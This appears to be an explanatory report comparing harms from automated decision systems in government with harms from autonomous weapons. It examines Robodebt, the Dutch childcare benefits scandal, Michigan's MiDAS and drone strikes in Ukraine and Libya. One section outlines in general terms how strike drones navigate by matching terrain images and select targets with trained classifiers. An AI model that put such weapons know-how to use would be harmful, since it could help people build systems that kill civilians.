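# Near-term harms of AI built into institutions, compared with autonomous weapons

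## What exactly is being compared, and who made the comparison?

Armies are testing weapons that find and attack targets on their own. Governments, hospitals, companies and the same armies have also put artificial intelligence (AI), or much simpler automated software, into work their staff already did, such as assessing benefit claims, screening job applicants or drawing up lists of military targets. Since the mid-2010s a number of writers have argued that this software is the nearer danger, even though autonomous weapons get more press coverage. Whether they are right depends a good deal on what one includes on each side of the comparison.

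On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone hit a wall near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Its operators had programmed it to fly to that station. According to the Ukrainian officers and drone experts in Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (2026), a New York Times report, the drone selected the exact object to strike once it got there, probably propane tanks. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a digest of that report, lists their evidence: the drones had cameras but no antennas, sent no radio signals, and carried cheap minicomputers.

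Until November 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme known as Robodebt to recover overpaid welfare. Its software took a person's yearly income from tax records, divided it by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Where the figures differed, it raised a debt. Someone who had worked for half the year and claimed benefits for the other half could therefore look like a cheat. Information Age's *Crude and cruel shameful Robodebt findings laid bare* reports that 526,000 people received debt notices.

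### The terms

Robodebt is a case of embedded AI, meaning an AI or automated system added to a process that people and organisations already ran. This definition is broad. Dividing by 26 is not machine learning, and a reader who uses "AI" only for software that learns from data would exclude the case. This report includes it because the harm came from automating a judgement about people and sending out the results in bulk, and a far more capable model in the same position could do the same. However, the broad definition means that some of the harm counted under embedded AI is only weak evidence about modern AI.

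An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses nearly these words in ICRC (2026), and so does the Pentagon, as Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains. ICRC's *Autonomous weapon systems and international humanitarian law* adds that the weapon strikes when its sensors detect something that matches a generalised "target profile", so the user does not choose, or even know, the specific target. These definitions depend on the human's role rather than the software's sophistication, so crude systems can qualify.

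The Zaporizhzhia drone fits the definition, but less clearly than the phrase "killer robot" suggests, because people picked the petrol station and left only the final choice to the machine. One of Kramer's experts called it "a preprogrammed tool trained in virtual reality to track specific objects".

Most military drones are remotely piloted, which means a human operator chooses the target and attacks it from a distance. Many of the drones in Ukraine carry AI, but Kramer describes its role in these models as the "last mile", the final stage of the attack after a pilot has selected the target. These drones are therefore still remotely piloted. Remotely piloted drones have killed people for many years, and those deaths could easily be counted by mistake as deaths from autonomous weapons.

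A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends options while a person formally decides. Examples include programs that score job applicants and programs that propose buildings to bomb. In a submission to the United Nations, the ICRC treats the military systems as tools. It says the legal duty to comply falls on the people who use a system, not on the system itself, and that a well-designed one may reduce harm to civilians. SIPRI (2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute, compares these military systems with autonomous weapons and finds that both affect the role of humans in targeting decisions.

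The distinction between the two depends on the word "formally". If an officer examines each recommendation and rejects the bad ones, the software is an adviser, but if the officer approves hundreds of them unread, the arrangement is little different from a weapon that selects its own targets, except that somebody's name is on the approval. Software of this kind is also embedded AI, because it is part of an office routine, much as Robodebt was, though its output is a list of people or places to attack. Whether the resulting deaths are counted as harms of embedded AI or of autonomous weapons may be enough to determine which looks worse.

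### Where the comparison came from

In March 2012 the British group Article 36 called for a ban on autonomous weapons. That October, seven non-governmental organisations met in New York and founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which launched publicly in London on 23 April 2013. The coalition's *Urgent Action Needed to Ban Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013) called for a treaty to ban these weapons before any army used them. The coalition argued that machines lack the judgement to tell soldiers from civilians in a confused setting, and that nobody could say whether the commander, the programmer or a manufacturer would answer for a wrongful death. It also argued that rival states would feel pushed to give up restraint, and that governments that risked fewer of their own soldiers might go to war more readily. The roboticist Noel Sharkey added that the campaign did not mean self-willed robots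 of the "Terminator" sort. These were all arguments for prevention, and none relied on a count of victims.

In July 2015, AI researchers joined in with an open letter released by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with extreme risks from technology. More than 20,000 people signed it, including Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, according to *AI Researchers Create Video to Call for Autonomous Weapons Ban at UN* (Cussins, 2017). The signatories feared an arms race in cheap weapons that would be feasible within years. They explicitly excluded drones whose human operators make all targeting decisions.

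The best-known images of autonomous weapons come from *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film that the AI researcher Stuart Russell presented at a UN weapons meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In the film, swarms of armed micro-drones carry out assassinations and terrorist attacks, according to *Stuart Russell Works with Future of Life Institute* (2017), published by Russell's own research centre, CHAI. The film had passed 70 million views by 2021, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Slaughterbots Sequel Warns of Widespread Proliferation of Lethal AI Unless UN Acts* (2021).

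Others, including Robert Munro, were by then worried about a more gradual danger. Munro ran a language-processing software company and had earlier worked in post-conflict development in Sierra Leone and Liberia. He observed that violent conflict rarely breaks out suddenly and that people cede power gradually for months or years beforehand, and he thought the same was true of machines. In *The threat from AI is real, but everyone has it wrong*, he wrote that "the danger from AI is incremental" and that the debate about a sudden robot apocalypse had missed how many decisions people were already handing over.

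Munro then scored several fields by how much control AI had and how dangerous that was. He rated the danger low in education, health and transport, and high in social networks, because their operators tune them for time spent on the site rather than the user's wellbeing. The only field he rated "very high" was killing enemies. He complained that the open letter came late, because an American officer had told him in 2011 that drones could already fire automatically and that the officer had decided to keep the fire button manual.

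The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci described the office side in more detail. In her 2016 talk *Machine intelligence makes human morals more important* (transcript by Amara), she imagined a hiring system that learns from the records of a firm's best employees and screens out applicants with a high future risk of depression. Nobody would notice, because no variable in the system is labeled as depression risk. A year later, in *We're Building a Dystopia Just to Make People Click on Ads*, Tufekci called the Terminator "a distant threat" and said that people should fear most how those in power will use AI to control and manipulate others. She was comparing this nearer danger with a humanoid robot run amok, not a drone with a target profile. In 2016 she had said of autonomous weapons that she did not even want to think what "error" would mean there.

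*Disruption Anticipated* (2018), from the London foreign-affairs institute Chatham House, directly contrasts killer robots with the much broader non-lethal uses of AI. It warns that a dominant focus on killer robots risks obscuring those other uses. The same passage says a move towards a ban on killer robots could still be useful, partly because settling whether a robot may take a life could make room to discuss everything else.

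These sources support the comparison less directly than it might seem. Munro and Tufekci were mostly arguing against science fiction, Chatham House was arguing about the balance of public debate, and none of them counted the harm from both institutional AI and autonomous weapons. They also wrote when a drone that selected its own target and killed civilians was still fictional.

### Accidents, misuse and structure

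These writers were drawn to the slow, ordinary cases partly because the harm in them didn't require anyone to have bad intentions. Tufekci made this point about Facebook and Google, blaming their business models rather than anyone's intentions. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, made the point more generally. They wrote that analysts usually divided the risks into accidents, such as a self-driving car misreading its surroundings and crashing, and misuse, such as a fraudster faking a voice to trick someone out of a password. Both labels direct attention to the last step before the harm, and to one person or system that should have behaved differently.

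They proposed adding structural risk, which arises from how a technology changes incentives and surroundings. Their main example concerns nuclear deterrence, which depends on each state being able to strike back after an attack. If AI lets one state track another's hidden missiles and submarines, the second state fears that it could lose its arsenal in a first strike. In a crisis, it then has a reason to escalate early, even if its aims are purely defensive. Nothing has malfunctioned, nobody has acted from malice, and the fighting that follows need not involve AI at all. Changing one actor's behaviour in such a situation would leave the risk roughly unchanged. They compare it to an avalanche, where it can be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

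The categories overlap, as in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's own example of the fatal Uber crash in 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but that engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared a car that braked too readily would look bad beside competitors' cars, and because they were under pressure to impress a new chief executive. The crash was an accident with a structural cause, and arguably involved some recklessness. Whittlestone and a colleague conclude in *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* that structure is best understood as a perspective one can take on any risk. If so, it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural.

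Krueger (2023), in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, objected to the word "accident" because it makes an obvious risk that people failed to take seriously sound like bad luck. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. To him, "structural" is the word that suggests no one is to blame. A commenter on Whittlestone's post suggested a scale borrowed from law that may be more useful, running from intent through known side effects, recklessness and negligence to true accident.

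Autonomous weapons and embedded AI both raise concerns beyond their most obvious categories, which are misuse for weapons and structure for embedded AI. The campaigners' fear of an arms race was a structural argument from the start. The Robodebt inquiry's findings, as summarized in *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) by Australia's financial regulator, APRA, fall under every category: inaccurate results, a rushed "quest for savings", and dishonesty to hide that the scheme had no legal basis.

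### Three claims that travel together

When people say that ordinary AI is the real danger and killer robots a distraction, they are usually making more than one of these claims:

1. The present-harm claim: embedded AI does more harm today than autonomous weapons do.
2. The attention claim: concern about killer robots and similar scenarios draws attention and action away from embedded AI.
3. The long-run claim: harms from gradual integration can build up into a catastrophe.

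Each claim needs its own kind of evidence. The present-harm claim needs a tally of deaths, money wrongly taken, and jobs or treatment wrongly refused. For both institutional AI and weapons, the tally has to compare harm with what would have happened without the system. Tufekci grants that a hiring system may be less biased in some ways than the managers it replaces, and some of the experts in Kramer's report argue that a weapon that can recognise its target is safer than a shell that can't. A rising toll from autonomous weapons would count against the present-harm claim, and so would evidence that human clerks did just as badly. It is also hard to find a common unit for half a million debt notices and three deaths.

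The attention claim is that concern about autonomous weapons leads people to neglect harms from institutional AI, such as welfare software. Seventy million views for *Slaughterbots* do not show this. Better evidence would be reporters, funders or legislators who dropped institutional AI when they took up weapons. The claim would be weakened if interest in both subjects rose together, or if alarm about weapons first brought people to the wider subject of AI harms.

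Counting today's harms can neither establish nor refute the long-run claim. Its defenders need to explain how small harms add up and identify signs that institutions are losing the ability to reverse course. Its critics can point to institutions that caught their mistakes. Robodebt supports either view. The government stopped the scheme and reduced the debts to zero, but only after some three years of heavy public criticism. In the commissioner's judgement, the official checks and balances did nothing to hinder the scheme during that time.

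A person can hold any one of the three claims and reject the other two. A welfare lawyer might hold only the present-harm claim. She might think wrongful debts far outweigh a handful of drone deaths, but see plenty of reporting on both and expect the courts to keep correcting the worst cases. A military lawyer who counts every death from AI-recommended strikes as a harm of weapons might conclude that weapons do more harm and expect no catastrophe from office software, but still believe that drone footage draws coverage away from benefit errors, which deserve more. Someone who thinks both have done little harm so far and get about the right amount of public attention might still worry about a scenario that Whittlestone includes among the structural risks, in which competent people with no bad intentions gradually hand control to AI systems because that is the only way to keep up with their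 competitors.

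## What harm have autonomous weapons done so far?

Confirmed deaths from autonomous weapons are few. The best-documented are the three in Zaporizhzhia, though investigators had to infer that no human chose the final target. Two older reports, from Libya and eastern Ukraine, describe drones attacking soldiers autonomously, but the evidence for both is weak. Most of the case for fearing these weapons is a forecast of what armies and armed groups could do with large numbers of them, and the claim about present harm does not depend on that forecast.

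### How a strike drone becomes autonomous

A small strike drone usually carries a camera and an explosive charge. The camera sends video by radio to a pilot, who steers the drone into the target. To replace the pilot, engineers have to automate the route, the choice of target and the final dive.

Before launch, an operator picks the drone's destination and loads pictures of the terrain along the route. In flight, an onboard computer compares those pictures with the camera's view and corrects the course, so the drone doesn't need a satellite signal. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching images of the ground in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a Ukrainian investigation of Russian long-range weapons.

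Choosing the target is the newer part. Developers train the software on labelled pictures of a few categories, such as trucks or fuel tanks. Near the destination, the software scores how closely any part of each camera frame resembles one of those categories, and the drone turns towards a match that scores high enough. A cheap drone may attempt only to recognise a fuel tank, which is much easier than working out whether the tank supplies an army or whether somebody is standing next to it.

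In the final dive, the computer keeps the chosen object in the middle of the picture until impact. Many piloted drones in Ukraine already have this "last mile" function, and Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), a summary of New York Times reporting, describes both sides using it. These drones already carry the camera and the computer, so they may differ from autonomous weapons in little more than software.

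Jamming gives both armies in Ukraine a reason to let drones pick their own targets. Defenders broadcast noise on the frequencies drones use, which breaks up the pilot's video, and the drone is lost, often close to the target, where the jammers are. A drone that can stay locked on a target its pilot has already picked will survive jamming that starts late in the flight. One that picks its own target needs no radio link, and because it transmits nothing, defenders who listen for radio signals get no warning. The head of the Ukrainian defence ministry's new AI centre told the Associated Press that AI was "about our survival". The interview, published by NDTV as *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies*, reports that many newer systems shift towards autonomous functions when jammed.

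### The cases on record

In 2020, forces allied with the Libyan government in Tripoli pursued the retreating troops of the commander Khalifa Haftar. A panel of experts monitoring the UN arms embargo on Libya reported in March 2021 that drones and autonomous weapons "such as the STM Kargu-2" had hunted those troops down. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish quadcopter that can circle over an area and dive on a target. According to the panel, it could attack without a data link to its operator. Several news outlets reported that a robot might have killed people on its own for the first time.

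The panel itself did not identify any particular strike by a Kargu-2 in autonomous mode, or any death from one. It also wrote that the troops had been "remotely engaged", which suggests that pilots carried out at least some of the attacks. STM, the manufacturer, said afterwards that the drone does not attack unless an operator presses a button. STM had reasons to say this, since its product had turned up in an embargoed country, but the panel mainly had evidence that the weapon had been in Libya and published little on how anyone had used it. Libya is therefore a possible case of harm from autonomous weapons, with no known number of deaths.

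The second report appeared in June 2026 and concerns a test that supposedly took place two years earlier. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone developer, said ten quadcopters had flown towards Russian positions in a "Terminator mode", with no link to a pilot. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* relays his account that nobody could watch the attack live, and that pilots later sent in other drones and found the swarm had hit "a couple of soldiers" and one truck.

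UNITED24 Media, a Ukrainian outlet, calls these statements the only evidence. Kyiv has not confirmed the test, and the defence ministry's current rules require a human to verify targets. A developer may profit from a story about how capable Ukrainian drones are, although this story also involves conduct that the ministry now forbids. Some records already treat the claim as settled. *Autonomous AI Drones Cause Fatalities in Ukraine Combat Test* (2026), an AI-generated entry in an incident database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, describes the test as the "first confirmed instance" of AI systems killing people in combat. Tallies of harm based on such databases will therefore include an unconfirmed claim as fact.

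Meduza reports that Russia sent waves of small winged drones called Molniyas at Zaporizhzhia, and that some failed to explode and came down largely intact. Investigators found that these had no antennas and carried Nvidia's Jetson Orin, a small computer made for robots and machine vision. The computer in the drone that struck the city was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could open the stored terrain pictures and read the code. They said the code showed which kinds of object the drone was to recognise and attack.

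A missing antenna rules out a pilot, but it is not enough to show autonomy in the sense used here, because a drone with no pilot might simply fly to a preset point, as older cruise missiles do. Whether software chose what to hit depends on the code, and outsiders mostly have to rely on experts from one side of the war for what the code did. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the modules were its own, but that does not show what was running on them. The two wrecks that Ukrainian officials showed to reporters were also from other drones, not the one used in the fatal attack. Even so, the hardware, the radio silence and the stored data are consistent with one another, and this is much better evidence than exists for either earlier case.

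A Russian AI-controlled drone killed three civilians in Ukraine when it failed to get round a building near a petrol station and exploded, according to The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026). The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Developers had trained the drone's software to recognise propane tanks, but it exploded before reaching any.

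It is therefore hard to say how much of this harm came from autonomy. The Russian operators who picked the petrol station could have sent a piloted drone instead. A pilot with clear video might have avoided the building and hit the tanks, perhaps killing more people. Jamming might also have brought down a piloted drone before it arrived, in which case the three people died because this drone had no radio link to jam.

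Kateryna Bondar, who studies drones at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), called the strike the first documented case of a Russian drone with an autonomous system killing civilians. Her judgement carries some weight because she had earlier said that killer robots were not deployed in Ukraine, "at least not yet", in an interview published as GZERO Media's *In Ukraine's AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots*. Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which drew on more than a dozen interviews before the July strike, also found no weapon that could navigate and then detect, select and strike targets without a pilot.

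Other Russian models may already have met that description. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* lists the V2U, a strike drone that selects its own targets and that Ukrainian forces intercepted in October 2025, and the Geran-4, which Russia unveiled in 2026. The disagreement with Euromaidan Press is probably partly about how much a drone must do alone to meet the description. It makes little difference to the death toll, since The Insider notes that nobody had reported deaths from Russia's earlier tests of independent targeting.

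Ukraine is also testing drones that choose their own targets, in Russian-occupied Crimea. Its former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has acknowledged the tests, and Meduza knew of no reported deaths from them by late August 2026. Ukraine's more advanced automation targets machines. *Ukraine Scales Up Autonomous Drones That Intercept Shaheds* (Zavadska, 2026) describes a system that automates 95% of the work of intercepting Shaheds, the long-range attack drones that Russia sends at Ukrainian cities. Shooting down an uncrewed drone harms nobody directly and may save people on the ground.

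Air defence systems can still kill people by mistake. In April 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot missile battery misidentified a US Navy jet as an incoming missile and shot it down, killing the pilot. The defence analyst Paul Scharre writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the battery was in automatic firing mode and launched once its commander had ordered the launchers to be ready. Under the definition used here, the pilot's death arguably counts as harm from an autonomous weapon, and it happened years before anyone campaigned against such weapons.

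### Why the larger drone toll does not count

Remotely piloted drones have killed far more people than autonomous weapons have. From February 2022 to the end of April 2025, UN human rights monitors counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones in Ukraine. Some of those deaths may be war crimes, but pilots steer most of these drones by live video, so the deaths are not evidence about weapons that select their own targets.

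Writers often confuse autonomous weapons with remotely controlled ones. *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, an article in an AI newsletter, includes among its examples a Ukrainian speedboat that shot down two Russian fighter jets, although human pilots were controlling it. It also cites Vladimir Putin's statement in April 2025 that Russia had made 1.5 million drones in a year, but that figure covers drones of all kinds, few of which could have selected a target. Deaths from AI-compiled target lists, such as those from Israel's Lavender system, should not be counted as harm from autonomous weapons either, because a person formally approves each strike.

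Associated Press' *UN-backed talks consider possible rules on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026), published on 16 November, gives the most recent overall account. It reported activists as saying that armed drones able to strike independently had been used in "select instances" in places such as Ukraine and the Middle East, but had not been widely rolled out. The agency repeated this five days later in a story that ran as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The activists want a treaty and have reason to stress how common the weapons have become, so their concession that use is still limited is fairly believable. In the second story, Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, said that the weapons "enable atrocities", but the story cites no incidents or numbers to support him.

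The true toll may be higher than the known one. Small Wars Journal notes that a drone without a data link may leave no operator logs or video. A drone that detonates also destroys its own computer. Investigators at Zaporizhzhia learned as much as they did partly because some of the drones failed to explode. Autonomous drones could have caused some of the deaths now attributed to piloted ones.

Counting landmines as autonomous weapons could raise the toll much further. The ICRC has described them as rudimentary autonomous weapons, because a mine goes off when it senses a person or vehicle, without anyone choosing that particular victim. Mines and leftover explosives kill or injure several thousand people a year. The other side of the comparison, AI built into institutions, includes Robodebt, which was just as crude. Excluding mines seems reasonable in a comparison about AI, but excluding them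 while counting Robodebt makes the present-harm claim easier to prove. It is probably fairest to make the comparison twice, once including crude automation on both sides and once excluding it from both.

### Could they kill far more people?

Stuart Russell, who presented *Slaughterbots* in Geneva, has argued for years that the main danger is scale. An attack with ten thousand piloted drones needs thousands of pilots, any of whom may hesitate, refuse or tell others. A small team could launch the same number of autonomous drones. The 2015 open letter, which called autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", added that they would need no costly or rare materials, unlike nuclear weapons, so they would become cheap and reach the black market and terrorists.

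Some of this has held up well. The computer in the Zaporizhzhia drones costs a few hundred dollars. Nvidia does not sell it in Russia, but Ruberry notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (2026) that it is available on resale markets, and Nvidia admits that it cannot track every unit. Ukrainian intelligence found another in a Russian cruise missile, with markings that dated it to March 2025, well after Western export restrictions began. Restrictions that failed to keep the part from Russia are unlikely to keep it from a well-funded militia. In *The AI drone that killed on its own* (2026), the campaigner Steve Staples worries that the next such drone could be trained to find people instead of tanks, and writes that nothing prevents this. He is right about the technology, since ordinary security cameras already detect people.

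The weapons specialist Amy McAuliffe (2026, *Ukraine war speeding lethal race toward fully autonomous drones*) considers it plausible that hundreds to thousands of fully autonomous drones will operate on one battlefield within a few years, given the technology's progress and the pace of production on both sides. But none of the cases above involved thousands of drones, and one developer is the only source for the case involving ten. There is also no documented attack in which an armed group used a drone that selected its own victims.

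Autonomous weapons could also escalate a conflict without anyone wanting mass killing. Gerald Mako argues in the Small Wars Journal article that if one side fields swarms that attack without approval, others will feel compelled to automate their defences. The two automated forces could then react to each other faster than any commander could intervene. He compares the result to a "flash crash", the sudden market plunge that can follow when trading programs respond to one another's sales. Ukraine offers little evidence for or against this, because Russia and Ukraine were already fighting a full-scale war when they began these tests, so a drone's mistake could hardly start one. A tense border between two states at peace would be a better test, but so far nobody has reported an exchange between automated forces in that setting.

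The most direct reply to the fear of mass killing came soon after *Slaughterbots*, in the risk researcher Alexey Turchin's *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?* (2018). Turchin set out conditions under which autonomous weapons could become a global catastrophic risk, a term that usually means a threat of worldwide harm: general AI would have to arrive late compared with narrower AI and manufacturing, drones would have to cost less than a dollar each, defences would have to lag behind, and armies would have to adopt swarms as a strategic weapon for killing civilians. He thought swarms alone were unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, though he accepted that they could contribute to the collapse of civilisation in a new world war.

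The price condition is still far from being met. The Jetson computer alone costs hundreds of times Turchin's figure, without the airframe or explosives. Production has changed more. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that an event with ten million deaths would qualify as a global catastrophe. Even if all 1.5 million drones in Putin's figure had been autonomous and each had killed one person, a year of Russian output would have fallen well short of that, and no real weapon performs that well. But a few large countries could close the gap if they chose to, which was much harder to imagine in 2018.

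Defences have also improved. According to UNITED24 Media, interceptor drones now account for nearly 30% of Ukraine's aerial kills, and they reduce the need for far more expensive missiles. They help Ukraine against Shaheds after years of preparation, but a city at peace would have few interceptors or none.

Turchin's doubts about a worldwide catastrophe therefore still look sound for the next few years, but they hardly apply to an attack that kills thousands. Such an attack would not require drones that cost a dollar. The computers for ten thousand drones would cost $5 million at $500 each, which many states and some armed groups could afford. The attackers would still have to buy or build the drones, obtain explosives, and store and launch everything without being noticed. They would also need software that could reliably steer around a building, which the drone at Zaporizhzhia failed to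 do.

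## What happens when public agencies automate decisions about people?

The harm done by benefit agencies is much better documented than the harm done by drone operators. Courts, parliaments and auditors have publicly examined several automated benefit systems, partly because most of the victims survived and could sue. The best-documented cases are in Australia, the Netherlands and the US state of Michigan. In each place, officials demanded money from tens or hundreds of thousands of people who owed far less or nothing at all.

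### Robodebt

Robodebt ran from about July 2015 to November 2019. Its central step was to spread a year's income evenly over 26 fortnights, which created false debts for people whose income varied. Suppose, to simplify the benefit rules, that a recipient can earn $100 a fortnight without losing any benefit and loses 50 cents of benefit for each dollar above that. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, earns nothing for the other 13 fortnights and rightly claims the full benefit. Averaging turns her yearly income of $26,000 into $1,000 in every fortnight. On that figure, her benefit should have been lower by 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100), or $450 a fortnight. Over 13 fortnights, the software calculates a debt of $5,850 that she doesn't owe.

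Averaging can also err in the claimant's favour. Someone who stayed on benefit all year and earned $600 every second fortnight should have lost $3,250 of benefit, but averaging gives a reduction of only $2,600. The large false debts fell on people who left benefits when they found work, because the software assigned part of their wages to months when they had earned nothing.

In practice, the department often averaged over whatever employment period the employer had entered, according to a passage of the royal commission's report reprinted by Self-Employed Australia. An employer who entered the whole tax year for a six-month job would cause the same error.

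Recipients had to explain any mismatch, and those who failed to do so then owed the computed amount. The reviews reached back to the 2010–11 financial year, as APRA notes, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left five or more years earlier. Others could not answer because of disability or distress, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. The department kept markers on file that should have excluded vulnerable people or got them more help, but staff applied them inconsistently and the markers often lapsed.

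*Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia judgment that approved the latest settlement, puts the unlawful debts that the government claimed from about 433,000 people at A$1.763 billion or more. The government collected about A$751 million of this from sources including later benefits, tax refunds and bank accounts. The number of people who received notices is higher, at 526,000, probably because some notices rested on other evidence.

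In late 2014, before the scheme began, the social services department's own lawyers warned that averaging might not comply with the law, which required using actual fortnightly income. The 2015 cabinet proposal did not mention averaging and falsely stated that the way of assessing income would not change. Cabinet expected the package to save A$1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt. Once the letters went out, recipients complained publicly, and members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which reviews government decisions, repeatedly rejected averaging. The department did not appeal these losses to the tribunal's higher level, where rulings were public, so each loss cancelled one debt but left the method in place.

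Some recipients killed themselves. The court wrote of "many documented cases" of deaths connected to a debt but gave no total. The settlement compensates close relatives who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. A figure of 2,030 deaths, which the department released in 2019 and which still circulates, counts deaths from every cause among people who had received a letter, so it does not show how many deaths the letters caused.

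The government refunded or cancelled the debts and paid about A$112 million in a first settlement. It agreed to pay another A$475 million after the royal commission uncovered documents about what officials had known. People who had repaid money on debts based wholly on averaging can take A$1,750 without giving evidence, or claim individually, with compensation for psychiatric illness capped at A$50,000. The law firm that runs the payments expects to start on the individual claims in mid-2028, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. About 125,000 people have registered, according to The New Daily's *Australia’s biggest class action settlement approved* (2026). The affair's total cost to the government, which the article puts at more than A$2.4 billion, is well above what cabinet had hoped to save.

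### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch case lasted longer and often cost each family more. From 2005 the tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance and held them responsible for the paperwork, even when a childcare agency had filled it in. *Jeugdbescherming en de toeslagenaffaire* (2022), a study by the national statistics office (CBS), describes an "all-or-nothing" approach. If officials found a fault, such as a missing signature or a parent's failure to pay their full share of the fees, they reclaimed the allowance for the whole year. A parent who had received €12,000 and underpaid the childminder by €300 could owe all €12,000.

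Officials also investigated parents in groups, under an "80/20" approach that assumed most parents in a suspect group were cheating. If they decided that a parent had acted with intent or gross negligence, they refused a repayment plan based on what that parent could afford.

From 2013 the authority used a risk-classification model to help decide whom to check. The model learned from earlier correct and incorrect applications, scored new ones and passed those with the highest scores to staff. One input was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. Amnesty International reported in *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) that the staff who checked a high-scoring application received no explanation of its score.

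Parents and advocacy groups complained for years. In 2017, Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act. She is now the junior minister in charge of redress. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws began exposing the matter in the autumn of 2018, and the government resigned over it in January 2021.

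By the end of 2025 the state had recognised 43,753 victims, according to ministers' answers in the Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2026), but the true number is uncertain. The full assessment accepted 14,805 parents whom a quick first check had turned down. However, people closely involved in the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents, according to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026). The ministry did not expressly deny this, but said nobody could reach a sound figure without reassessing every file. If NRC's sources are right, at most about 24,000 of those recognised were real victims.

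The gravest harm was to children. Judges authorised the removal of 3,532 children from affected families, according to justice ministry lists cited in the Commissie Toeslagen en Uithuisplaatsingen's *Erfenis van onrecht* (2025), the report of an independent commission chaired by Mariëtte Hamer. One girl, taken into care at three months old, came home in 2026 after 11 years and 9 months. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) reports her story and an estimate that only 5% of the removed children have returned. It says all these removals followed the false accusations, but the lists can't confirm this because they contain no dates, and some children may have left home before the tax authority demanded anything. The lists also omit removals that parents agreed to under pressure, so the number could be too low or too high.

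The number of child removals the scandal caused is disputed. CBS compared just under 5,000 victims with similar families who had claimed the allowance without being wronged. The victims' families had faced more child-protection orders even before the tax authority pursued them, partly because more of them were poor or had a single parent. CBS found no evidence that the scandal raised the rate further. Hamer's commission formally interviewed 35 children and 64 parents. It concluded that in almost every family it spoke to, the scandal had done enough damage to lead to a removal.

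Both findings could be right. CBS measured an average effect over three years without knowing whether a family owed €1,500 or €50,000. It looked at protection orders in general because it could not study removals separately. The commission's interviews are good evidence that debts broke up some families, but poor evidence of how often this happened. The scandal probably separated some children from their parents, but 3,532 is not an estimate of how many.

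Redress has been slow and expensive. The government had spent about €6.9 billion by the end of 2025 and has budgeted more than €11 billion in total. Recognised parents receive at least €30,000, and €40,400 on average after the full assessment. Courts have given the redress agency a deadline for deciding a case 17,937 times, and it missed 14,083 of those deadlines. The foundation that handles most claims for further damages completes about 300 a month and would need to complete at least 675 a month to meet the end-of-2027 target, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

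### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency began using MiDAS, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, in October 2013. The software compared claimants' statements with employers' records and, until August 2015, could issue a finding of fraud without any official looking at the case. One of its methods, "income spreading", made the same error as Robodebt over a shorter period by dividing the wages an employer had reported for a quarter evenly across its weeks. A worker who lost her job halfway through a quarter therefore appeared to be hiding wages for weeks in which she had earned none.

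MiDAS then sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. According to a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), the questionnaire often went to an online account that the claimant no longer checked, and failing to reply within ten days led to an automatic finding of fraud. The agency demanded the money back plus a penalty of four times the amount, and could take it from wages and tax refunds. A disputed $2,000 became a $10,000 debt before interest. Some claimants went bankrupt.

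The agency finished reviewing 62,784 fraud findings in 2017. The software had made 40,195 of them alone, and 85% of those were wrong. Employees had played some part in the other 22,589, of which 44% were wrong. In total, about 44,000 findings were false. The error rate may have been lower with employees involved because they caught some errors or because they had easier cases. They still let many errors through, perhaps partly because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence should raise doubts.

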